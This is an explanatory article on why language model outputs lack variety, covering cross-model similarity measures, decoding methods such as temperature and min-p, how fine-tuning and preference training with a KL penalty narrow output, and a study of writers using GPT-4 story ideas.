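| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
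| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| BLEU (shared wording) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Different models thus tend to give answers with similar content but different wording, headings and sign-offs. The exact values of *N* need some care, however. A score of 0.905 doesn't mean that the models are 90 percent alike. Most random pairs answer different requests, so their embeddings are bound to be far apart, which pushes *N* towards 1. If the distance for random pairs were 0.30, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas, *N* would be only 0.62. (This is a rough illustration, since the two studies used different embedding models.)

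BLEU has nearly the opposite problem, because a model rarely repeats even its own wording. The distance between answers from the same model is therefore already close to the distance between random pairs, and a small difference between models lowers *N* a lot. Qiu and colleagues recommend using *N* only to rank the measures.

To measure change over time, one study compared five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, using one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that did. The embedding distance between different models' answers fell by 10 percent, consistent with Patel and colleagues' findings, while the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6 percent.

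The count of 14 out of 21 treats every measure as equally important. The distance between models rose by only 1.2 percent for BLEU. It rose by 169 percent for stock closing phrases and 78 percent for vocabulary richness, but neither matters much to someone looking for ideas. The increase in sentence-matching distance is more interesting, because that measure followed human judgments of meaning most closely. It suggests that the points models make have come to differ more, though their answers remain broadly similar. But the difference in length between models' answers also grew by 31.5 percent, which may explain part of the increase, since the extra sentences in a longer answer may have no counterpart in a shorter one.

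Model size could also have affected the trend. Few families release a comparable model every year, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't hold size constant. The three Qwen models, for example, have 14, 14 and 9 billion weights. Nearly all the models in the study are small, and even the three accessed through commercial services are lightweight versions, so the largest models may behave differently. Patel and colleagues included larger models, but had only one answer per request and relied on embeddings alone. The evidence that models have converged in broad meaning is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have diverged in their specific points.

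### Switching to another model

Models differ considerably in how long their replies are and how many headings they use, so someone may well prefer one model to another for those reasons. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, an article about Wenger and Kenett's study, therefore goes too far when it suggests that people's preferences among chatbots are probably "entirely in the eye of the beholder".

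Switching models is less promising for someone who wants a new idea. A person who gets a river metaphor from one model will usually get another river metaphor from the next. The benefit also depends on the models. In Jiang's data, switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the answers more than switching to DeepSeek-V3 did. The answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similarity of 0.75, not far above the 0.70 to 0.72 typical of different ideas, but embeddings can't show how much of the change was in the ideas and how much in the phrasing.

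heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* reports advice from the research that anyone developing an original concept or product should brainstorm with a diverse group of people instead of relying on AI. Wenger and Kenett's results give this some support, since people's answers varied much more than the models' did. But their participants worked alone, and a group that discusses its ideas may lose some of that variety.

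## Does favouring likely words make outputs uniform?

A language model only supplies probabilities for the next word, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks the word. A model can predict that most people would write "river", and decoding can still sometimes pick another word. A common explanation for this sameness, that language models give the most typical answer because they predict likely words, confuses these two steps.

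### A perfect predictor would be as varied as people

Suppose that when people complete a certain sentence, 50 percent use continuation A, 30 percent B, 15 percent C and 5 percent D. In pretraining, the model's loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. As Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain, minimizing the average loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities *p* and the model's probabilities *q*:

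KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A model that gives the four continuations their true probabilities has an average loss of 1.14. If it exaggerates the probability of the most likely one, so that the four probabilities are 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007, the loss rises to 1.28. If it predicts A with certainty, the loss is infinite, because people sometimes write something else.

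A model that learned the true distribution of human answers and sampled from it unaltered would therefore reproduce human variety. Out of a hundred users, about fifty would get A and five would get D. Two users' answers would match as often as those of two people picked at random. A user who asked ten times would get answers like those of ten different people, which could well vary more than ten attempts of their own. The model would also reproduce human clichés. If most people compare time to a river, most of its answers would too.

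Real base models depart from this ideal mostly by being too random. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang had base models from four families continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. They compared the models' entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their choices are, with their loss on human text. The two should be equal if a model has learned the human distribution, but the entropy was much higher, and the gap grew as the text got longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had found the same drift in GPT-2.

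The likely cause is that errors accumulate. When the model draws an odd word, the text it has to continue looks less like its training data, so its next prediction is worse. Larger models barely reduce this error for ordinary prose. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimated for stories, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. High entropy is the opposite of what one would expect if prediction alone made text uniform, but it doesn't show that base models have as many ideas as people, since incoherent text is unpredictable too.

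### How decoding sharpens the probabilities

To keep long texts coherent, developers usually alter the probabilities before drawing a word. The simplest method, greedy decoding (temperature 0), always takes the most likely word, so everyone who sends the same prompt should get the same text. It can also be less reliable than sampling at higher temperatures. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that with very long inputs, greedy decoding more often caused models to generate text without stopping. In eight of the ten affected models, the problem became steadily rarer as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.

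Lowering the temperature τ is a milder way to favour likely words. Dividing the raw scores by τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, this means squaring each probability. The squares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365. Dividing each square by 0.365 gives new probabilities of 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007.

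Top-p sampling removes unlikely words altogether. With *p* = 0.9, A and B together reach only 0.8, so the decoder also keeps C, which brings the total to 0.95. It then drops D and rescales the rest.

The chance that two independent draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ*p*ᵢ². At temperature 1, it is the 0.365 just calculated.

| Decoding method | A | B | C | D | Chance that two draws match |
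|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.365 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | 0.29 |

The common explanation is partly right, because decoding that favours likely words does make outputs more uniform. It may explain some of the repetition that Jiang and colleagues measured. They describe their main settings as highly random, but top-p made them less random than unaltered sampling.

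### The effect compounds over a long text

Decoding sharpens every choice in a text, so the loss of variety compounds. In the example, the effective number of continuations (the exponential of the entropy) is 3.13 at temperature 1 and 2.25 at temperature 0.5, a drop of 28 percent. Over ten independent choices, the effective number of texts falls from about 91,000 to 3,300, a drop of 96 percent. The effect of top-p also compounds. It excludes D, which has only a 5 percent chance of coming up at each step, but 40 percent of the ten-choice texts that the model would otherwise have written contain at least one D.

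Sharpening also acts on words rather than ideas, so it can promote an idea that isn't the most common. Suppose 40 percent of people compare time to a river and 60 percent compare it to a criminal, split evenly between six words such as "thief", "robber" and "burglar". Greedy decoding would always choose the river, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise the river's share from 40 to 73 percent.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) shows a more extreme form of compounding, in which GPT-2 is trained on its own output over several rounds. With top-p set at 0.8, the chance that two randomly drawn words matched rose from about 1 in 115 to 1 in 48. With unaltered sampling, it fell to about 1 in 191. Retraining a model on its own output is very different from answering a user, but the comparison separates the effect of truncation from that of prediction.

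### Why raising the temperature is a poor cure

Raising the temperature to restore variety also raises the probability of words that make no sense in context, because a model gives some probability to every word in its vocabulary. Suppose the four good continuations share 99 percent of the probability in the same proportions as before, and 10,000 bad ones share the remaining 1 percent equally, so that each bad one has a probability of one in a million.

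| Temperature | Chance that two good draws match | Share of all draws that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 84% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 barely increases the variety of good draws, but it cuts the chance of drawing twenty good words in a row from 82 to 20 percent. Verine and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model. As the temperature rises, the model's coverage of human text typically improves, then declines, eventually falling below its level at temperature 1. High temperatures can thus reduce useful variety as well as quality.

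*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found only a weak link between temperature and novelty. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* reports that when Wenger and Kenett raised the temperature in their creativity tests, answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish that failed the task.

Smaller increases are safer but achieve less. In *Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation*, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 increased the ratio of different words to total words only from 0.484 to 0.524. Even that may overstate the gain, because the outputs also got shorter, and shorter texts tend to have a higher ratio. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that an ordinary assistant at temperature 1.2 wrote less varied stories than a version trained for diversity did at 0.8.

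*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that raising the temperature added variety even when models were already thinking in several languages before answering. But thinking in several languages at temperature 1 gave about as much diversity as thinking only in English at temperature 2.

### Can a better cutoff remove the bad words?

Top-p doesn't work well as a cutoff at high temperatures. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) explains that top-p can let in very unlikely words once the probabilities are flat. In the example at temperature 2, top-p at 0.9 would keep the four good words and 88 percent of the bad ones.

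Min-p sampling instead drops any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. With the fraction set at 0.1, it would remove all 10,000 bad words from the example and keep all four good ones. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that min-p can only reduce diversity at a fixed temperature. Any gain in diversity must therefore come from the higher temperature that min-p makes usable.

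*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported that the method improved both quality and diversity. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalysed the human ratings behind that claim and found that the original analysis had left out a third of them. They compared min-p with two other methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures and, after correcting for the number of tests, found a significant advantage for min-p in only one of twelve comparisons. In a second human study by min-p's developers, the method did better only at settings where its own scores were lower than at other settings.

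Jiang and colleagues found that the sampling method min-p, at temperature 2, reduced the number of nearly identical answers, but most pairs of answers remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about whether other changes made when the model is used could work.

### Good and bad words are mixed together

Min-p worked perfectly in the invented example because every good word was more likely than every bad one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for real models, using 14 across its experiments. In one test, a Qwen model was writing a story that began with "In". The researchers forced it to continue with each candidate next word in turn and let it finish the story greedily. They counted a candidate as valid if a language model scored its story at least 9 out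 of 10.

Stories about the last library scored 10 with the top candidate, "2045", and with "Obsidian", ranked 201st. The candidate ranked 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded", and its story scored 7. "Cartoons", ranked 42,273rd, led to another story that scored 10, but a cutoff low enough to include it would also let in many bad words. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of order calibration, meaning that the model doesn't reliably rank valid words above invalid ones.

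They repeated the test at random points in answers to NoveltyBench prompts and followed the alternatives for up to three words. Even the best possible cutoff had to exclude some valid words to keep out invalid ones, and the trade-off worsened with each additional word. Larger models did only slightly better.

To estimate how much variety this removes, the researchers built a filter that allowed only valid words for the first two steps, then let the model continue normally. The resulting texts had a mean embedding distance of 0.40. For ordinary methods, they used the most diverse settings that kept at least 80 percent of outputs valid. The mean distance was 0.33 for top-k (which keeps a fixed number of top words), 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and temperature alone. These averages are imprecise, with a spread of 0.11 to 0.15 around each, and the filtered texts shared only slightly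 less wording than the top-k texts. The labels are also approximate, since the judge agreed with people on only 81 percent of texts.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call the second problem a failure of shape calibration, meaning that models distribute probability very unevenly among valid words. Asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile". To study this more exactly, they asked models for random digits or a random US state, where they could list every valid answer. They also tried a cutoff that kept as many top-ranked words as there were valid words at each step. With this cutoff, a Llama model reached full validity and full diversity on the states. The model had ranked all the valid words above the invalid ones, and the usual methods failed because they cut off the ranking in the wrong place. When the digits had to satisfy a limit on their sum, even keeping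 the right number of words wasn't enough.

They also prove that the loss of diversity compounds under temperature scaling, assuming that valid words rank above invalid ones and that probabilities fall by a constant ratio from each word to the next. They define diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the total number. If nearly every output must be valid, diversity is at most about 2^(−*m*), where *m* is the number of steps with at least two valid words. With ten such steps, it is at most about one thousandth.

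This is a demanding standard, because it treats all valid answers as equally desirable, and people don't choose evenly either. In the example with four continuations, a perfect copy of human behaviour would score only 0.09 over ten steps. The study therefore gives good evidence that ordinary decoding misses many valid answers, but it doesn't measure how far models fall short of human variety.

Better decoders may need information besides a word's rank. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses a classifier to decide when sampling at a high temperature is safe, and reports a better balance of accuracy and diversity than with min-p. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) first samples a short statement of what the text will be about and then writes the text. Raising the temperature only for the first step kept outputs coherent for longer than raising it for every word. Cao and colleagues prove that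 a decoder could, in principle, remove excess randomness without sacrificing coverage of human text by considering how unpredictable the text would become after each candidate word. Their procedure requires too much computation to use because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate at every step.

### The gap between assistants and base models

Decoding can't explain why assistants are narrower than base models under the same settings. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared the two at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The base models had two to five times as many effective choices per word, and at the start of an answer the difference could be as large as 12 choices for the base model against 1.2 for the assistant. The difference must come from post-training, which changes the probabilities before decoding. A slightly higher temperature does little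 to reverse this. When one word has 97 percent of the probability and three others have 1 percent each, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 only lowers the top word to 94 percent.

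## How does post-training narrow what a model writes?

Assistants produce less varied text than base models at the same settings because post-training moves probability from many acceptable continuations to a few. Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning can each reduce variety, and each stage starts with the variety left by the previous one.

### Copying a narrow set of examples

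Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so a model that minimized it perfectly would be exactly as varied as its examples. But pretraining text comes from millions of writers, while fine-tuning responses may come from a small group of people or from a few other models. If those sources compare time to a river nine times out of ten, the fine-tuned model should do so just as often, even if only four in ten writers on the web would make that comparison.

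The Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons before it answers, learned from an especially narrow set of examples. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million responses written by just two other models. Karouzos and colleagues found that its output lost far more variety during this fine-tuning than at any later stage.

### From preferences to probabilities

Preference optimization starts from raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. Developers assume that each response *y* has a reward *r*(*y*), and that the share *p* of raters who prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

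*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)]))

Under this assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An even split means equal rewards, and a 60/40 split means a difference of 0.405.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these rewards, then adjust the language model to raise its average reward. With no other constraint, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring response every time, and that might just be a response that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which punishes the model for moving away from a reference model. If π₀ stands for the reference model's probabilities and π for those of the model in training, the quantity to maximize is

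Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model, but the examples below use the base model for simplicity.

One can find the best π exactly. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

−β Σ π(*y*) ln [π(*y*) / (π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β))]

The expression π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) isn't yet a probability, because its values for all responses add up to some number *Z* instead of 1. Dividing by *Z* fixes that:

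π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

The quantity to maximize is then β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). Training can't change *Z*, and the divergence is never negative, so the quantity is largest when π equals π\*. The ideal trained model therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, but it has the same optimum.

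### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

Suppose a base model is equally likely to compare time to a river or a thief, and 60 percent of raters prefer the river. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the river's odds by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the trained model uses the river 98 percent of the time. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 50 to 97 percent.

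*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule that training raises the raters' odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), to the power 1/β. It reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the ideal trained model would give the river if the base model had no preference.

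| Raters who prefer the river | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens with synonyms, where the trained model picks one word nearly every time even though people barely care which one a writer uses. But by their own formula, the strength of this effect depends on β. At β = 0.1, a 52/48 preference becomes 69/31, which still leaves some variety. The less popular word disappears only at much lower values of β.

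The harm from this exaggeration depends on why the raters split. If 40 percent of people really do like the thief better, the trained model almost never gives them what they want. But if everyone slightly prefers the river and some raters clicked carelessly, favouring the majority corrects their mistakes. A single reward for each response can't distinguish these two cases. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of this was probably noise.

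### Small differences and exact ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same optimum to compare any two responses. Since *Z* cancels out, their odds are

π\*(*y*₁)/π\*(*y*₂) = [π₀(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₂)] × exp([*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)]/β)

When two responses are equally likely in the base model, a small difference in reward can make the trained model choose the higher-reward one almost every time. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes that response about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other. Even a model that optimized the training objective perfectly would therefore have almost no variety in its responses.

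When responses differ in base probability as well as reward, β determines how much extra reward a rarer response needs to become more likely than a familiar one. In one of their examples, the familiar response has a reward of 0.75, and a response about 6.7 times rarer has a reward of 1. The optimum favours the familiar response when β is above roughly 0.13 and the rarer one when β is below that. Weakening the penalty by lowering β can therefore make a rare response the most likely one, but that response may then crowd out the familiar one.

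When answers earn exactly the same reward, however, the ideal trained model keeps their base odds relative to each other. In mathematics, for example, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential is then the same for all correct answers, whatever the value of β. If the base model used one method fifteen times as often as another, so does the ideal trained model. Such training doesn't restore neglected answers, but in theory it doesn't make the correct ones less varied either.

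Training can narrow a model's output more than the theory predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum should have been a mixture of 1s and 2s, unless the base model almost never wrote 2.

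Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They consider a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each answer. A small training step changes an answer's score in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the current average reward)

When two answers are equally good, training boosts the likelier one more because the model produces it more often. Suppose a model gives good answer A 30 percent of the time, equally good answer B 20 percent, and a bad answer 50 percent. The average reward is 0.5, so the boost is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B. A starts with 60 percent of the good answers. If training follows the equation until the bad answer's share drops to 1 percent, A has 83 percent of them, and when that share reaches 0.1 percent, A has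 93 percent.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that this happens regardless of any KL penalty. A penalty changes what training maximizes, and at the new optimum, equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the base model. Their account fits best when the penalty is weak or absent, as it often is in training for mathematics and code. Real models also use the same weights for all their answers, so reinforcing one answer can make others more or less likely. Still, in a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up mostly in one region, even with a bonus for exploring.

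GX-Chen and colleagues counter this by giving rarer good answers extra reward. Every answer above a quality threshold gets a bonus of β × ln(base probability of a common good answer / its own base probability), which exactly offsets the common answer's higher base probability. If the common answer is four times as likely as a rarer one and β is 0.1, the rarer answer's bonus is 0.14. With this change, many runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often.

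The gains on open-ended requests were less clear. The starting model gave 4.01 functionally different answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard reinforcement learning methods and 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of the remedy. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with or without the remedy. The standard methods reduced diversity so little here that the remedy had little to restore.

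### Splitting the penalty

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, which may seem odd, since without it the ideal model would give only the top-scoring response. Their complaint is that one number controls two things. The penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π‖π₀) = −Σ π(*y*) ln π₀(*y*) − *H*(π)

The sum, called the cross-entropy, is large when the trained model writes things to which the base model assigns low probability. *H*(π) is the entropy, which is large when the trained model spreads its probability widely. Raising β gives more weight to variety, but it also keeps the trained model closer to the base model, including its faults.

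Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight α and keeps β as the weight on the cross-entropy. The optimum is then proportional to π₀(*y*)^(β/α) × exp(*r*(*y*)/α), and setting α equal to β restores the ordinary penalty. In the river example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the river's share from 98 to 88 percent. At α = 1, the share is 60 percent, the same as among the raters.

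Soft Preference Learning has an effect like raising the temperature, but for whole texts instead of single words. It keeps the ranking of complete texts, so a garbled story stays less likely than a good one. But it flattens the base probabilities along with the rewards, so very high values of α still make worse texts more likely.

Slocum and colleagues asked models for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model trained with DPO kept naming its doctor Amelia and giving her an ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, names and relationships varied more, but some stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α set to twice β also varied the names and relationships, with far less garbled text.

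On general chat prompts, the method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It beat top-p, top-k and min-p in six of them. It also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts, it did 10 percent better than DPO, although DPO did best on easy and medium ones. The best results came from values of α well below 1, because quality suffered at full proportionality. The split therefore gives developers better control over the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

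### Raters prefer familiar text

The mathematics so far implies that equally good answers keep the relative odds they had in the base model when training reaches its optimum. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters break these ties. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may choose the more predictable of two equally good responses, which the paper calls typicality bias.

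To measure it, the team used HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. They measured how typical each response was by its average log probability per token under a large base model, then tested whether the more typical response in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

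More typical text tended to get higher ratings. Typicality had a weight α of 0.57 with a Llama base model and 0.65 with a GLM base model. (This α is unrelated to the one in Soft Preference Learning.) An increase in typicality of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. The effect remained, with a weight of 0.46 to 0.49, in an analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted statistically for correctness.

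Two responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or organization, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity. The team also found that five smaller base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs from four preference datasets. That comparison is weaker evidence because it didn't control for quality, and in one dataset GPT-4 had made the choices instead of people.

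To see how such a bias would narrow a model, suppose that the reward is the response's true quality plus α ln π₀(*y*). Inserting this into the optimum multiplies π₀(*y*) by exp(α ln π₀(*y*)/β), which is π₀(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Any positive α makes the power greater than 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole texts. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7, so a river metaphor twice as likely as a thief metaphor in the base model would become about 104 times as likely.

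That figure is almost certainly too high. The team estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, which is that average times the number of tokens. For responses of *T* tokens, the power should therefore be 1 + α/(β*T*). With the same values, that is 1.57 for a ten-token joke and 1.06 for a hundred-token paragraph. At β = 0.01, it would be 6.7 for the joke and 1.57 for the paragraph.

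*Verbalized Sampling* therefore gives good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that this bias is a main cause of mode collapse. The bias probably matters most when answers are short and penalties are weak. Collapse can also happen without it, since an ordinary 60/40 preference can give the preferred option a 98 percent share.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Most studies compare only a base model with a finished assistant. The developers of Olmo 3 released the model after every stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much variety each one removed. They compared three lines of training from the same base model, with 7 billion weights:

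- The Think line learned to reason before answering, through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct line went through the same stages but learned to answer directly, from a broader mix of examples.
- The RL-Zero line skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions, all with the same decoding settings. The table shows the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

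| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss in both full lines came from fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. The KL optimum therefore can't fully explain the narrowing, though much of the theoretical work concentrates on it. DPO removed 23 percent in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that it removed little in the Think line because fine-tuning had already left little to remove.

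They attribute the smaller fine-tuning loss in the Instruct line to its broader examples, but the Instruct model's developers started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62 percent, rather than from the base model. The Instruct model's 38 percent loss is therefore what remained after a partial recovery. This suggests that more varied examples can restore some lost diversity, but it doesn't show what those examples would have done to a base model.

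The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity without any KL penalty, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always causes rapid collapse. But they also improved much less than Think, solving 50 to 61 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K at the first attempt, compared with Think's 93 percent. A language model judged their stories no better than the base model's. They may have stayed varied partly because training changed them so little. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model a lot when the reward strongly favours one approach. On GSM8K, that stage alone reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 37 percent of the base model's level.

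Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether reasoning before answering made the Think model's answers similar. They inserted an empty block where the reasoning would go, so that the model answered immediately. Accuracy on hard problems dropped sharply, but they report that diversity didn't recover on any task, and they conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

Their detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On contested questions, the mean embedding distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. But when the model summarized Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose considerably for two collections of news articles. At least some of this extra variety came with lower quality, because summaries from one of the news collections got much worse.

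The test also covers only one way of changing how people use the model. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for several answers with their probabilities restores much of the lost variety. Other prompts might too, unless training has also reduced the model's steerability, its ability to adopt a perspective or style on request.

### Does training remove only bad answers?

Some researchers argue that the narrowing is mostly quality control, because a base model makes many different mistakes and training removes them. If sixteen attempts at a problem give ten different wrong answers and training eliminates them all, measured diversity falls but nothing useful is lost.

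Karouzos and colleagues tested this objection on six tasks with checkable answers and found it largely right for some code but largely wrong for following instructions. They measured diversity among all sixteen outputs and then among only the correct ones, to see how much of the loss remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the loss remained among correct programs, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The figure was 38 percent on MBPP, another programming set, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and 83 percent on IFEval, where the model has to follow instructions such as a word limit.

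Another comparison holds accuracy fixed. Without its reasoning, the Think model solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt, the same as an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. But the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 percent from majority voting, which takes the most common of sixteen answers, compared with 7 percent for Think. A difference in error rates therefore can't explain these results.

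Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often improves a model's success in a single attempt but worsens its success over several attempts. If training only moved probability from wrong answers to right ones, both would rise. Suppose a base model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of three problems in one attempt. In ten attempts, it will almost certainly solve all three. After training, it always solves two but never the third, so training must have removed a correct solution along with the errors. Its single-attempt score has risen from 50 to 67 percent, but its ten-attempt score has dropped from nearly 100 to 67 percent.

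Variety matters most in stories, but they have no answer key, so this kind of accounting isn't possible for them. A language model preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, and some of the lost variety was surely incoherence. But the Instruct model's stories also became more alike after fine-tuning, when it could already write as an assistant. The mean distance between them fell by about a quarter during DPO and reinforcement learning, from 0.276 to 0.202. Probably not all of the stories lost at that stage were bad.

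## Does writing with AI make people's work more alike?

Researchers test whether AI makes people's own work more alike by comparing texts people wrote with it to texts similar people wrote without it.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to write alone, 100 to a group that could click a button for one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 to a group that could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten people with the option took at least one idea. Participants couldn't paste the ideas into their stories or change the software's prompt to GPT-4.

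A separate group of 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing that some of the writers had been offered AI ideas. The novelty score averaged their ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered how well it suited its audience and whether it could become a published book.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
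|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points ("10.7%") | +0.72 points ("8.9%") |

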